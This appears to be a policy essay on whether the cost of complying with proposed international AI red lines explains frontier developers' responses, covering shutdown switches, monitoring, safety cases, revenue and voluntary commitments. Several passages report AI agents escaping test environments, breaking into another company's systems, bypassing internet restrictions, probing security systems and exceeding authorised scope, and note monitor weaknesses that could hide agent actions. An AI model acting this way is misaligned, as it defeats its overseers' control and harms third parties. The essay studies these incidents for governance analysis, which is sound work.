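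The phrase "capable of" causes a further difficulty, because a model may be able to improve itself without permission even if it has never tried. To comply, a developer would need technical barriers that prevent any training job from starting without a person's approval. These seem affordable, but showing that a very capable model could not get around them would cost much more.

OpenAI's own threshold for self-improvement suggests what a more measurable line might look like. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. At that point too, OpenAI is to halt until it has specified safeguards. The company's goal for March 2028, an automated AI researcher, might well come close to meeting the first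 test. OpenAI is therefore working towards a level at which its own policy could require it to stop, at least for a while.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a signatory of the Call, made another proposal. He warned in November 2026 that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he wants developers to agree on limits for their models, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Such a limit would be easier to check than an authorization. It could also cost developers far more, because it would restrict how good a model may become even if people supervised its training carefully. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be set.

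Of the eight original examples, only the red line on self-improvement would hurt frontier developers in something they care about a great deal under a plausible reading, and not just an extreme one. This does not establish whether they resisted it.

### Switching off a hosted model

The termination principle would prohibit developing systems that "cannot be immediately terminated if meaningful human control over them is lost". The switch itself costs little for a model on the developer's own computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research task that uses a model and can stop the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each time a task requests more output, the system checks whether the task still has permission. If Control Room fails, the model also stops.

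*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software that grants permission briefly stores recent answers, and that OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. According to the same report, OpenAI says its public services are more centralised and that it can already take them offline. The invented developer earns about $3.4 million an hour, so a false alarm that stopped everything for a working day would cost it some $27 million. But the red line requires only that the developer be able to stop the system, which any sensible company wants anyway.

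It is harder to know when to press the switch. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Until then it did not know it had lost control of a system, so even an instant shutdown switch would not have helped.

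OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with new monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents' escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. The replay was an easier test than live use because OpenAI built the monitoring after studying the incident. The monitors were tested live in September, when a model in training reached the internet without permission. They flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

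Monitoring accounts for most of the compliance cost. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts it at roughly 20% of the computation that the company monitors, though the share varies widely between tasks. The figure covers models in training and evaluation, so it is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 1% for classifiers that filter customers' requests. The invented developer, with its $5 billion of research computing, would spend as much as $1 billion a year on monitoring. This estimate will soon be too high if the cost of monitoring falls as quickly as the cost of classifiers did.

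After the July incident, OpenAI also wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from securing its research systems. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. OpenAI chose to bear these costs without any treaty, so they are part of its baseline.

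Even OpenAI might fail a strict version of the test. Its August procedure aimed for an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity coming to light, and gave staff another 30 minutes to decide whether the alarm was false. If "immediately" is measured from the decision to stop the system, 35 seconds is probably fast enough. But an hour is not immediate if the clock starts when control is lost, and no developer could guarantee to notice every loss of control at once.

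A better model may reduce the need for the switch. OpenAI reported that in tests based on the July incident, run without the safeguards that customers' versions have, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get at the surrounding security systems in 56% of cases and Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but the tests covered one kind of misbehaviour in an artificial setting. The September escape happened after OpenAI had announced these results, though it involved a different model that was still in training.

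### Switching off a published one

A developer that has published a model's weights can do little more than delete the download page. Copies will already be running on computers in many countries, some without an internet connection, and the developer does not know who has them.

Whether releasing an open-weight model breaks the red line depends on who must be able to stop the system. The organisers base their example on the termination principle in the Universal Guidelines for AI, which requires the institution that set up a system to shut it down once human control can no longer be ensured. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own server can comply by turning off the server, so on this reading published models can stay on the market. The commercial cost is small, at least as long as the model cannot copy itself to somebody else's server.

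The Call's example, however, applies to the development of systems. If the developer must be able to stop every copy, no published model can comply. The wording also sets no capability threshold, so in principle it would cover a modest translation program as well as a model as capable as Astra. A defender could answer that people do not lose meaningful control of a translation program, and negotiators would surely add a threshold. Above that threshold, companies would have to keep their models on computers they could still access. This would change very little for OpenAI, which already does this with its flagship models, but a company that attracts customers mainly by letting them download its best model would have to find another way to attract them.

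## Having to prove compliance before release

Read narrowly, the Call's four behavioural examples would cost most frontier developers little, provided that developers can satisfy an inspector. But even when a rule is easy to follow, compliance can be impossible to prove, just as a driver who has never had an accident cannot prove that she never will. If inspectors demanded near-certainty before release, a developer might have to withdraw all its products, even if it sold nothing that the ban was meant to cover.

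This possibility is the best case for the economic explanation. The argument has four premises:

1. Behavioural red lines require developers to show in advance, with high confidence, that a system will not cross them.
2. Developers of current language models cannot show this.
3. They must therefore withhold those models.
4. Most of their revenue comes from those models.

### What the Call's supporters wrote

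The first two premises come from *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post that supporters of the Call published on launch day. Policymakers and experts would define each line precisely enough to test. Developers would then have to prove compliance, and any that could not would have to redesign their systems. The post considers whether the developers of today's language models could prove compliance and concludes that, for many such systems, "probably they cannot."

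They give two reasons. First, nobody can trace in enough detail why a language model produces a given answer, so nobody can say with high confidence how it will behave. Second, if such an analysis were possible, it would probably show that the model crosses the line, because language models learn largely by imitating what people have written, and people do not always behave safely. The supporters also consider statistical error bounds insufficient because of jailbreaks.

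If a tester sends a model 3 million randomly chosen requests for forbidden help and it refuses them all, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about one in a million. At 10,000 such requests a day, that means at most about one failure every hundred days on average. But the figure holds only while future requests resemble the tested ones, and it would no longer apply if somebody found a trick that always gets past the model's refusals and posted it online.

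Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had already made a similar argument in *Make AI safe or make safe AI?*, a paper that followed the British AI summit of 2023. The blog post *Red Lines* (2025) reproduces much of it, along with a blogger's hostile comments. Russell objects to building a system first and reducing its bad behaviour afterwards. Training with human feedback makes unacceptable answers rarer, he writes, but does not justify high-confidence statements about them. He wants developers to offer formal arguments whose assumptions a regulator can question. He also wants compliance to be hard enough that developers have to improve their safety engineering, so he expects the most useful red lines to be ones that a simple output filter cannot enforce.

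In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) imagined a history of aviation in which companies breed ever larger birds to carry passengers. The regulator refuses to certify the birds because in tests they eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean. Russell argued that AI companies had chosen a technology that nobody can certify, and that this was their problem, not the human race's. He said he kept hearing from the industry that it could not comply with any rule requiring high-confidence statements, and that such a rule would let China take over the world. He named no company and is a critic of the industry, so this is weak evidence of what companies believed, but it suggests that the commercial objection was circulating a year before the Call.

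### Russell's remarks at the launch

At the press briefing on launch day, Russell said that companies "can comply by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe" (Field and Welle, 2025, *A 'global call for AI red lines' sounds the alarm*, The Verge). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Russell also denied that red lines impede economic development, saying that people can have AI for medical diagnosis without accepting AGI that nobody knows how to control.

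His first remark makes compliance sound almost free, since a company loses no current revenue by not building something new. But on the same day, the supporters wrote that many language models already in use would probably fail the test, and a company that sells those models cannot comply just by giving up a future project.

Even if the economic claim is true of a whole economy, OpenAI could still lose revenue. If a hospital buys a specialised diagnosis program instead of a chatbot subscription, its patients may be just as well off, but the money goes to a different company. There was also no ready replacement for general-purpose chatbots. Russell admitted in 2024 that his preferred alternative, systems that are uncertain what people want and therefore defer to them, was still some distance from replacing ChatGPT or Gemini.

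He has a better argument about the long run. In an interview with Sinha, *‘AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct’*, he pointed out that people will not board an unsafe aeroplane, and predicted that they will eventually stop using unsafe AI too. If so, strict red lines might increase the industry's income over several decades. But a developer that had to close its main product next month would still have a commercial reason to object.

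### Whether the Call demanded proof

The Global Call for AI Red Lines sets no standard of proof, and a government could enforce a rule strictly while accepting ordinary evidence of compliance.

The signatories wanted to build on companies' voluntary commitments, which are much less demanding than a requirement to prove compliance. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Developers test models for dangerous capabilities, usually during training and both before and after release, and set conditions for halting if their safeguards are insufficient. The OpenAI thresholds that the campaign cites had not kept the company's leading models off the market. OpenAI (2026) has since published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. A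 treaty applying similar rules to every developer would not have taken all models off the market.

The 2024 IDAIS statement puts the onus on developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the red lines, but it lists rigorous empirical evaluations as one way to do this, alongside quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, which Russell helped write, calls formal proof the gold standard for software but accepts that other approaches are possible. It also acknowledges concerns about whether compliance is technically feasible.

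The demand for some demonstration of compliance before release is well documented, although it comes from the Call's supporters and not from the letter. Near-certainty is only one version of that demand. Fast Company (2025) described the Call's red lines as narrow prohibitions and "not a blanket moratorium on AI innovation", yet a standard that every leading language model failed would come close to a moratorium. It is hard to believe that the OpenAI and Anthropic employees who signed had that in mind. But supporters published that standard on the day of the launch, so companies had some reason to take it seriously.

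### What a developer can show

The supporters ask for a "rigorous safety case". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to decisions about both developing and deploying a system. It takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk, which still allows some risk.

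*Safety Cases* (2024) describes one type of safety argument, the inability argument, that does not require anyone to understand a model's inner workings. For help with biological weapons, it might go like this:

1. A team of testers works out how someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe.
2. The testers design harmless substitute tasks that anyone following those plans would have to be able to do.
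3. They train the model to do the substitute tasks, and it still fails.
4. They argue that the training would have brought out the ability if the model had it, that later changes will not add the ability, and that real attackers are unlikely to find a plan the testers missed.

A developer can already make this argument for a weak model. It fails for a model that can do the tasks, and customers pay most for the most capable models. OpenAI could not use it for GPT-6 Astra's hacking because its own specialists had watched Astra break into hardened systems. The developer of such a model has to argue that the model's safeguards will hold against jailbreaks.

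*Safety Cases* and similar work weaken the premise that developers cannot show compliance, but several other papers support it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) points out that an evaluation that finds nothing wrong does not guarantee safety, because nobody can test every request in every context. It proposes estimating an upper limit on the probability that an action would cause harm and blocking the action if that limit is too high. But it calls designing systems with quantitative safety guarantees "an open problem". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise lists high-confidence assurance as a research priority, which suggests that developers cannot yet provide it.

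*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) surveys 21 governance instruments and finds a mismatch between the safety claims they require and the tests available. A tester can observe what a model does, but not whether it has a hidden objective it has had no occasion to act on. The paper proposes adding evidence from inside the model. One method, the linear probe, is a simple program meant to read a particular piece of information from the model's internal activity. Another, activation patching, replaces part of that activity to see whether the model's answer changes. These methods might strengthen the case that a model is safe, but they would not prove it.

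Even some people who want AI development to stop think requiring literal proof is too much. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, answers "No", on the grounds that such a proof is probably impossible even in principle. A proof covers a mathematical description of the world, and the description may be wrong.

What happens to the leading models therefore depends on which standard negotiators choose. The last column of the table is a rough judgement.

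| Standard | What the developer must show | Likely result for the leading models of 2025 and 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company policy | Tests and safeguards that the developer considers sufficient | They stay on sale |
| Reviewed safety case | An argument that satisfies an independent reviewer | Delays, restrictions and some refusals |
| Quantified guarantee | A very low probability of failure, even against skilled attackers | Most or all come off the market |
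| Formal proof | That no input can make the system cross the line | All come off the market |

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

One objection is that nobody could meet the strict standard. The supporters reply that nuclear regulators do not lower their requirements because a company cannot design a safe enough plant. They argue that the required level of safety should depend on humanity's need for protection, not on developers' abilities. This is a good answer to the claim that an impossible requirement must be unreasonable, but in giving it the supporters concede that the requirement might shut down the product.

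Russell's paper explains how the nuclear calculation works. Regulations define "core damage" as a physical state of the reactor. The operator identifies the component failures that could lead to that state, estimates how likely each is, and calculates how long the reactor should run before damage occurs. Suppose two cooling pumps each fail on one start in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million starts. But if one failure in twenty comes from a shared defect that disables both pumps, they fail together about once in 20,000 starts, or 50 times as often. A regulator who learns that both pumps came from the same factory can challenge the one-in-a-million figure.

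A language model has no comparable list of parts with known failure rates. The developer could treat the model's refusals and its classifiers as two barriers, but a disguised request that gets past one may well get past the other, and attackers will look for requests that do. Pump failure rates don't have to account for attackers, since sabotage is a separate problem with its own rules. Core damage is also much easier to define than substantial help with a weapon. The comparison is closer for the termination principle, because engineers can test a shutdown switch much as they test a pump.

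Early regulation of nuclear power was also less strict than the comparison implies. American regulators licensed dozens of commercial reactors before the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first comprehensive attempt to estimate the probability of a serious accident. Until then they relied mostly on design rules, wide safety margins and engineering judgement. Negotiators could begin the same way with AI, though they would have much less engineering knowledge to rely on.

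Medicines may be the better precedent. Regulators rely on trials to approve drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. *Red Lines* includes Russell's description of how they question those trials, for instance by asking whether results from adults apply to children. A treaty modelled on drug regulation would delay developers for a long time and lose them some products, but it would not require them to explain every answer their systems give. The comparison is weaker because some AI users, unlike patients, search for ways to make the product fail.

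### Whether developers would have to withhold their models

Even a developer that cannot meet the standard might not have to withdraw its products. Governments could allow several years for compliance, exempt existing models, or license a model only for vetted customers. They could also punish violations afterwards. According to Fortune (2023), Russell himself proposed that year that a system that crossed a red line should come off the market immediately and its developer should pay 10% of its annual revenue. Penalties alone would let a company keep selling an unproven model, but if a single successful jailbreak counted as a violation, the company might soon have to withdraw it.

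Russell has not softened his position since the launch. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing the pace of AI development. Russell told NDTV that this was like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60 (*On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*). He wanted a barrier that companies could pass only after demonstrating the necessary safety properties. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026) reports that he wrote in The Guardian that he would accept certification taking more than a year. Developers release new models every few months, so a year's wait would be expensive even for a developer whose model passed.

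In June 2026, the American government briefly withheld a leading model. Gilman recounts in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 three days after its release because it could carry out cyberattacks. The government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. Since nobody can prove such a model safe against every input, officials must have accepted something less than proof. We can't predict from one case how a treaty body would act, but a government that depends on an industry for growth will probably look for terms on which the product can return.

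### The revenue at stake

The premise about revenue is the easiest to accept. OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly all their money from language models, through subscriptions and usage fees. Google and Meta have enormous advertising businesses that would survive the loss of a chatbot, so the argument is weaker for them.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published audited accounts for the periods in the table. The figures are annualised, meaning that revenue from a recent month or quarter was multiplied up to a year. OpenAI's finance chief gave the first two, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). The Business Times reported the August figure in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026), and Axios reported the September one. Reuters reported the Anthropic figure in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65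 billion, source says* (2026).

| Company | Date | Annualised revenue | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $6 billion | Company statement, unaudited |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Over $20 billion | Company statement, unaudited |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | Over $40 billion | Press report, unaudited |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Near $70 billion | Anonymous sources, unconfirmed |
| Anthropic | End of July 2026 | Over $65 billion | One anonymous source |

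OpenAI's figure rose so much between August and September 2026 that the two reports may not measure the same thing. Either way, the 2025 figure and the growth the company expected at the time are more relevant to how it would have decided to react to the Call in September 2025.

Even under a strict standard, a developer could keep selling weaker models that it can show are unable to cross a red line. A company with annual revenue of $65 billion would lose about $2.5 billion if it had no revenue for two weeks. Anthropic presumably lost far less from the suspension of Fable 5, because customers could use its older models.

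A company could worry about the strict standard even if it thought the standard unlikely. If a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue saw a 2% chance of a treaty that closed its whole business, its expected loss would be $400 million in revenue for each year of closure. That would justify a good deal of lobbying, but it would also justify the much cheaper response of supporting the Call and asking for a standard of proof that a good developer could meet.

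### Safety cases before training

OpenAI moved closer to the supporters' position in September 2026, when it stated that safety cases should precede further frontier training runs. That month, it paused training of its most capable models after one of its agents bypassed internet restrictions. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

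The statement weakens the claim that developers could never commercially accept having to provide evidence in advance. In one respect it is stricter than a rule about release, because a developer that cannot make its case before training has no new model to sell. But it applies only to future training, so OpenAI could keep selling the models that earn its current revenue while the next one is delayed.

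OpenAI's statement also leaves open who would judge the safety case. If OpenAI's leadership decides whether it is good enough, the requirement is close to the company's existing policy. An outside reviewer with the power to reject it would bring the requirement much closer to what the Call's supporters wanted, and could make it much more expensive. OpenAI made the statement a year after the Call, following a summer of serious incidents, so it is poor evidence of what the company would have accepted in September 2025.

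## How AI companies responded

How a company responds to a proposed rule is evidence of what it thinks the rule would cost, especially when the response is itself expensive. A developer that pays lobbyists to fight a treaty has presumably compared their fees with what it stands to lose, whereas praising a treaty costs nothing.

### Who signed

Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines as individuals. The signatories named at its launch included Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI; Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind; and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. The campaign's list also includes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Peter Norvig, a director of engineering at Google. AFP reported that scientists at Microsoft signed too.

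Senior staff at AI companies usually own shares in them, so those who signed the call would have lost money if red lines had ruined the business. They may not have expected that, or they may have cared more about safety than about their shares. Their employers' tolerance is slightly better evidence that the call posed no serious commercial threat, since a company that saw one could have asked its chief scientist not to sign.

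Z.ai signed the call as an organisation. The Chinese developer, then called Zhipu AI, had also joined the safety commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s Zhipu AI joins 15 tech firms including Google, Microsoft* (2024). The American government put it on an export blacklist in January 2025, so a reputation for caution may have helped it abroad. Still, Z.ai publishes its models, so a broad reading of the red lines on weapons and shutdown would hurt it more than most companies.

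Other signatories could have made money from the Call. One was the TIC Council, which describes itself as the global trade association for independent testing, inspection and certification firms (TIC Council, 2026). Its members sell audits, and the Call's organisers want mandatory audits of advanced AI. VerifyWise, which sells AI governance software, also signed. Companies therefore had commercial reasons both to support and to oppose the Call, though any gain to auditors would probably be small compared with a frontier developer's revenue.

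### Silence from the large developers

None of the large American developers is on the campaign's list of organisations. A single web search found no public reply to the Call from any of them as a company, but it could easily have missed a blog post or a remark to a reporter. The search did not cover trade associations. One of them, the TIC Council, supported the Call, but it remains open whether any others opposed it.

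The Call gave companies little to object to because it did not specify what it would prohibit. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French Center for AI Safety and initiated the Call, told a critic online that naming a specific red line would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project", and that even the core team was unsure of the wording.

A company has little reason to fight a proposal that wouldn't harm it, or one that would cost it money but has no chance of being adopted, so its silence is consistent with either view. We assume that the three possible company views in the table are equally likely before we know how the company reacted. The table's probabilities of silence are invented.

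| What the company believes | Chance that it stays silent | Probability before we see silence | Probability afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The red lines are harmless | 90% | 33% | 50% |
| They are costly but unlikely to pass | 80% | 33% | 44% |
| They are costly and likely to pass | 10% | 33% | 6% |

The company's silence means it probably felt no immediate threat, but this hardly helps us choose between the first two rows. To choose, we need to know how companies treated similar duties that they expected to become law.

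### The fight over SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, who later signed the Call. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. These duties overlap heavily with the Call's behavioural examples on weapons, cyberattack and shutdown.

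OpenAI, Google and Meta publicly opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Meta argued that it would discourage developers from publishing their models, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it. Anthropic first asked for amendments. After legislators made many of them, it told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how risky their use was.

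So several frontier developers regarded duties of this kind as costly, at least when a state wrote them into a detailed law with penalties. That makes the second row of the table more plausible than the first for the behavioural red lines. The bill did not address nuclear launch, so the comparison does not apply to that red line. The comparison is also limited because Kwon's letter argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI instead of individual states. A company that prefers one national rule to fifty state rules might prefer one international rule even more.

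The companies were still interested in regulation in September 2025. In August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Two weeks before the Call, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Wiener's milder successor to the vetoed bill.

The Call's organisers had far less money than the AI industry. In December 2025, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) asked for $150,000 to pay for six months of diplomacy in a funding appeal titled *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*. A philanthropic adviser had recommended it for another $2 million over two years, but that money had not yet arrived. The industry was preparing to spend hundreds of times the $150,000 on American elections, and it had little reason to answer a petition to the United Nations.

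### Whether the Call only enforced existing promises

The signatories want red lines to "build upon and enforce" what companies have already promised. If the red lines did only that, they would add little cost and give companies few grounds to object.

ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* describes the main promise, which sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each would assess the risks of its models before and during training and at release, and set thresholds beyond which a risk would be "intolerable". If a company could not keep the risk below its threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

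These commitments were voluntary, and the companies reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed. They could also withhold commercially sensitive information from the public, though they agreed to share more with governments. As ITPro summarises them, the commitments come close to some of the Call's behavioural red lines but leave out much of its list, with no ban on mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. On impersonation, the companies promised only to develop ways for people to tell whether audio or images came from AI.

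The companies' promises differed, so a shared rule would have put a new burden on whichever company had promised least. CeSIA points out that OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research was a fivefold acceleration, Anthropic's was a doubling, and some companies had no threshold at all. If the speed of research doubled every year and a treaty applied the lower threshold to everyone, OpenAI would reach the treaty's threshold about 16 months before its own.

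CeSIA expected the more cautious developers to welcome common rules, which would stop less careful competitors from undercutting them. *CV Segerie 2026* lists a workshop in London in March where representatives of Anthropic, DeepMind and other frontier developers compared their thresholds and discussed harmonising them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the Call's organisers cite as a working example of red lines, had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic loosened that pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, the same week that it refused to drop its limits on military use. Under the revised policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

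Anthropic dropped a requirement that a red line enforcing its old policy would have kept in place. That red line would have restricted the company more in March 2026 than in September 2025, when its own policy still required the same thing.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers a July report by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute's seven reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause near danger thresholds, and called this "moving the goalposts". The panel was hardly neutral, since one reviewer was Stuart Russell, whose research centre co-organised the Call, and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, had signed it.

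Anthropic's competitive reason for the change partly supports the economic explanation, because it confirms that a leading developer found an existing safety promise too damaging to its business to keep under some conditions. But the damage would come largely from pausing while competitors continued, and a treaty would bind those competitors too.

The invented developer has $30 billion in annual revenue, and its next model would add $5 billion a year. A six-month pause would cost it $2.5 billion in new revenue, whether or not its rivals also paused. If they carried on and a tenth of its existing customers left for good, it would also lose $3 billion a year from then on. If everyone paused, those customers would have no better model to move to. A developer could therefore refuse to pause alone but still vote for a rule that made everyone pause, if it trusted the inspectors.

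### Costs that companies accepted in 2026

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made roughly this argument in a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories, along with Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Experts told Nolan that no company could credibly slow down alone without losing ground to less cautious rivals.

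Signing placed no immediate burden on AI companies, because the statement did not ask any of them to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause. Their support is still informative, because the statement asked the government to build tools for slowing AI development, which could later restrict the signatories' own products. A company that mainly feared setting a precedent for restrictions would not want its chief executive to make that request.

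Pausing training was more expensive. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks. Later that month, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

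OpenAI's wider pause in September, after a model in training escaped, lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape onto the internet, which the company fixed before resuming.

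Leaving all of the hypothetical developer's $5 billion of research computing idle for 11 days would waste about $150 million, and delaying the next model by 11 days would cost about the same. The $300 million total is 1% of the developer's annual revenue and is probably an overestimate, because the agents testing the defences used some of the computers.

OpenAI paused training for 11 days without waiting for its competitors, which counts against the view that commercial pressure rules out every unilateral pause. But the pause was short, and continuing would also have had costs, because an agent that breaks into another company's systems can bring lawsuits and frighten customers. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

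OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume, and announced it three weeks later. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A treaty with an independent inspector might have made the pause much longer.

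OpenAI also gave up a product, at least temporarily. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the company shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. OpenAI seems to have kept a red line at its own expense, but the model may have been a poor product as well as a dangerous one, since businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions either. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had released in September despite designating it Critical for cybersecurity.

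Analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* cites a report that employees of both companies were questioning whether their most advanced unreleased models could be made public safely, and that some doubted whether training of still more capable models should continue. A red line could therefore have reduced a company's revenue while pleasing many of its employees.

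### What the companies signed

By the end of 2026, the large American developers had signed several documents on AI safety as companies, but not the Call. The last column lists the first signatories of the Paris declaration.

| Company | Seoul commitments, 2024 | The Call, 2025 | White House accord, September 2026 | Paris declaration, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
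| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | No | No |

American companies may be avoiding the one text that asks for enforcement while signing those that let them set their own thresholds. But companies also rarely sign petitions that campaigners address to governments, whatever the subject.

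The White House accord is voluntary. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists Nvidia and xAI as its other signatories. On 3 December 2026 the companies agreed on dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each would hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will hire their own auditors and design the controls being audited, which is much less than the Call's organisers wanted. But they have accepted the expense of outside audits, which is part of what complying with a treaty would cost them.

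The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) comes closer to one of the Call's examples. It commits developers to build in a reliable way of stopping any model operations "within their control", even when a model is still in training or only the company's own staff use it. This is the termination principle, read narrowly. The phrase "within their control" excludes copies that other people have downloaded, which probably made it easier for Mistral and Hugging Face to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft evidently found this version acceptable. But they did so after a summer of escapes, and might have been less willing in September 2025.

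The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and one of the Call's organisers, the French Center for AI Safety, complained that the declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the signing, later argued at a summit in Barbados in late November that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles before they could enter a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. By then 11 heads of AI companies had signed. If governments took up his suggestion, refusing the principles would become expensive, and a signature would no longer be good evidence of what a company expected them to cost.

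## Whether governments refused for economic reasons

Only governments could adopt the Call's red lines, and two days after the launch the American government seemed to refuse. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control." His speech strongly supports the economic explanation if he said this because red lines would have cost American companies money.

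But he did not mention the Call or any of its examples. Judging by the United Nations transcript, he came closest when he warned that improper use of AI could "reinforce systems of political control and social engineering", which resembles the Call's example of mass surveillance. This warning hardly counts as opposition to that red line.

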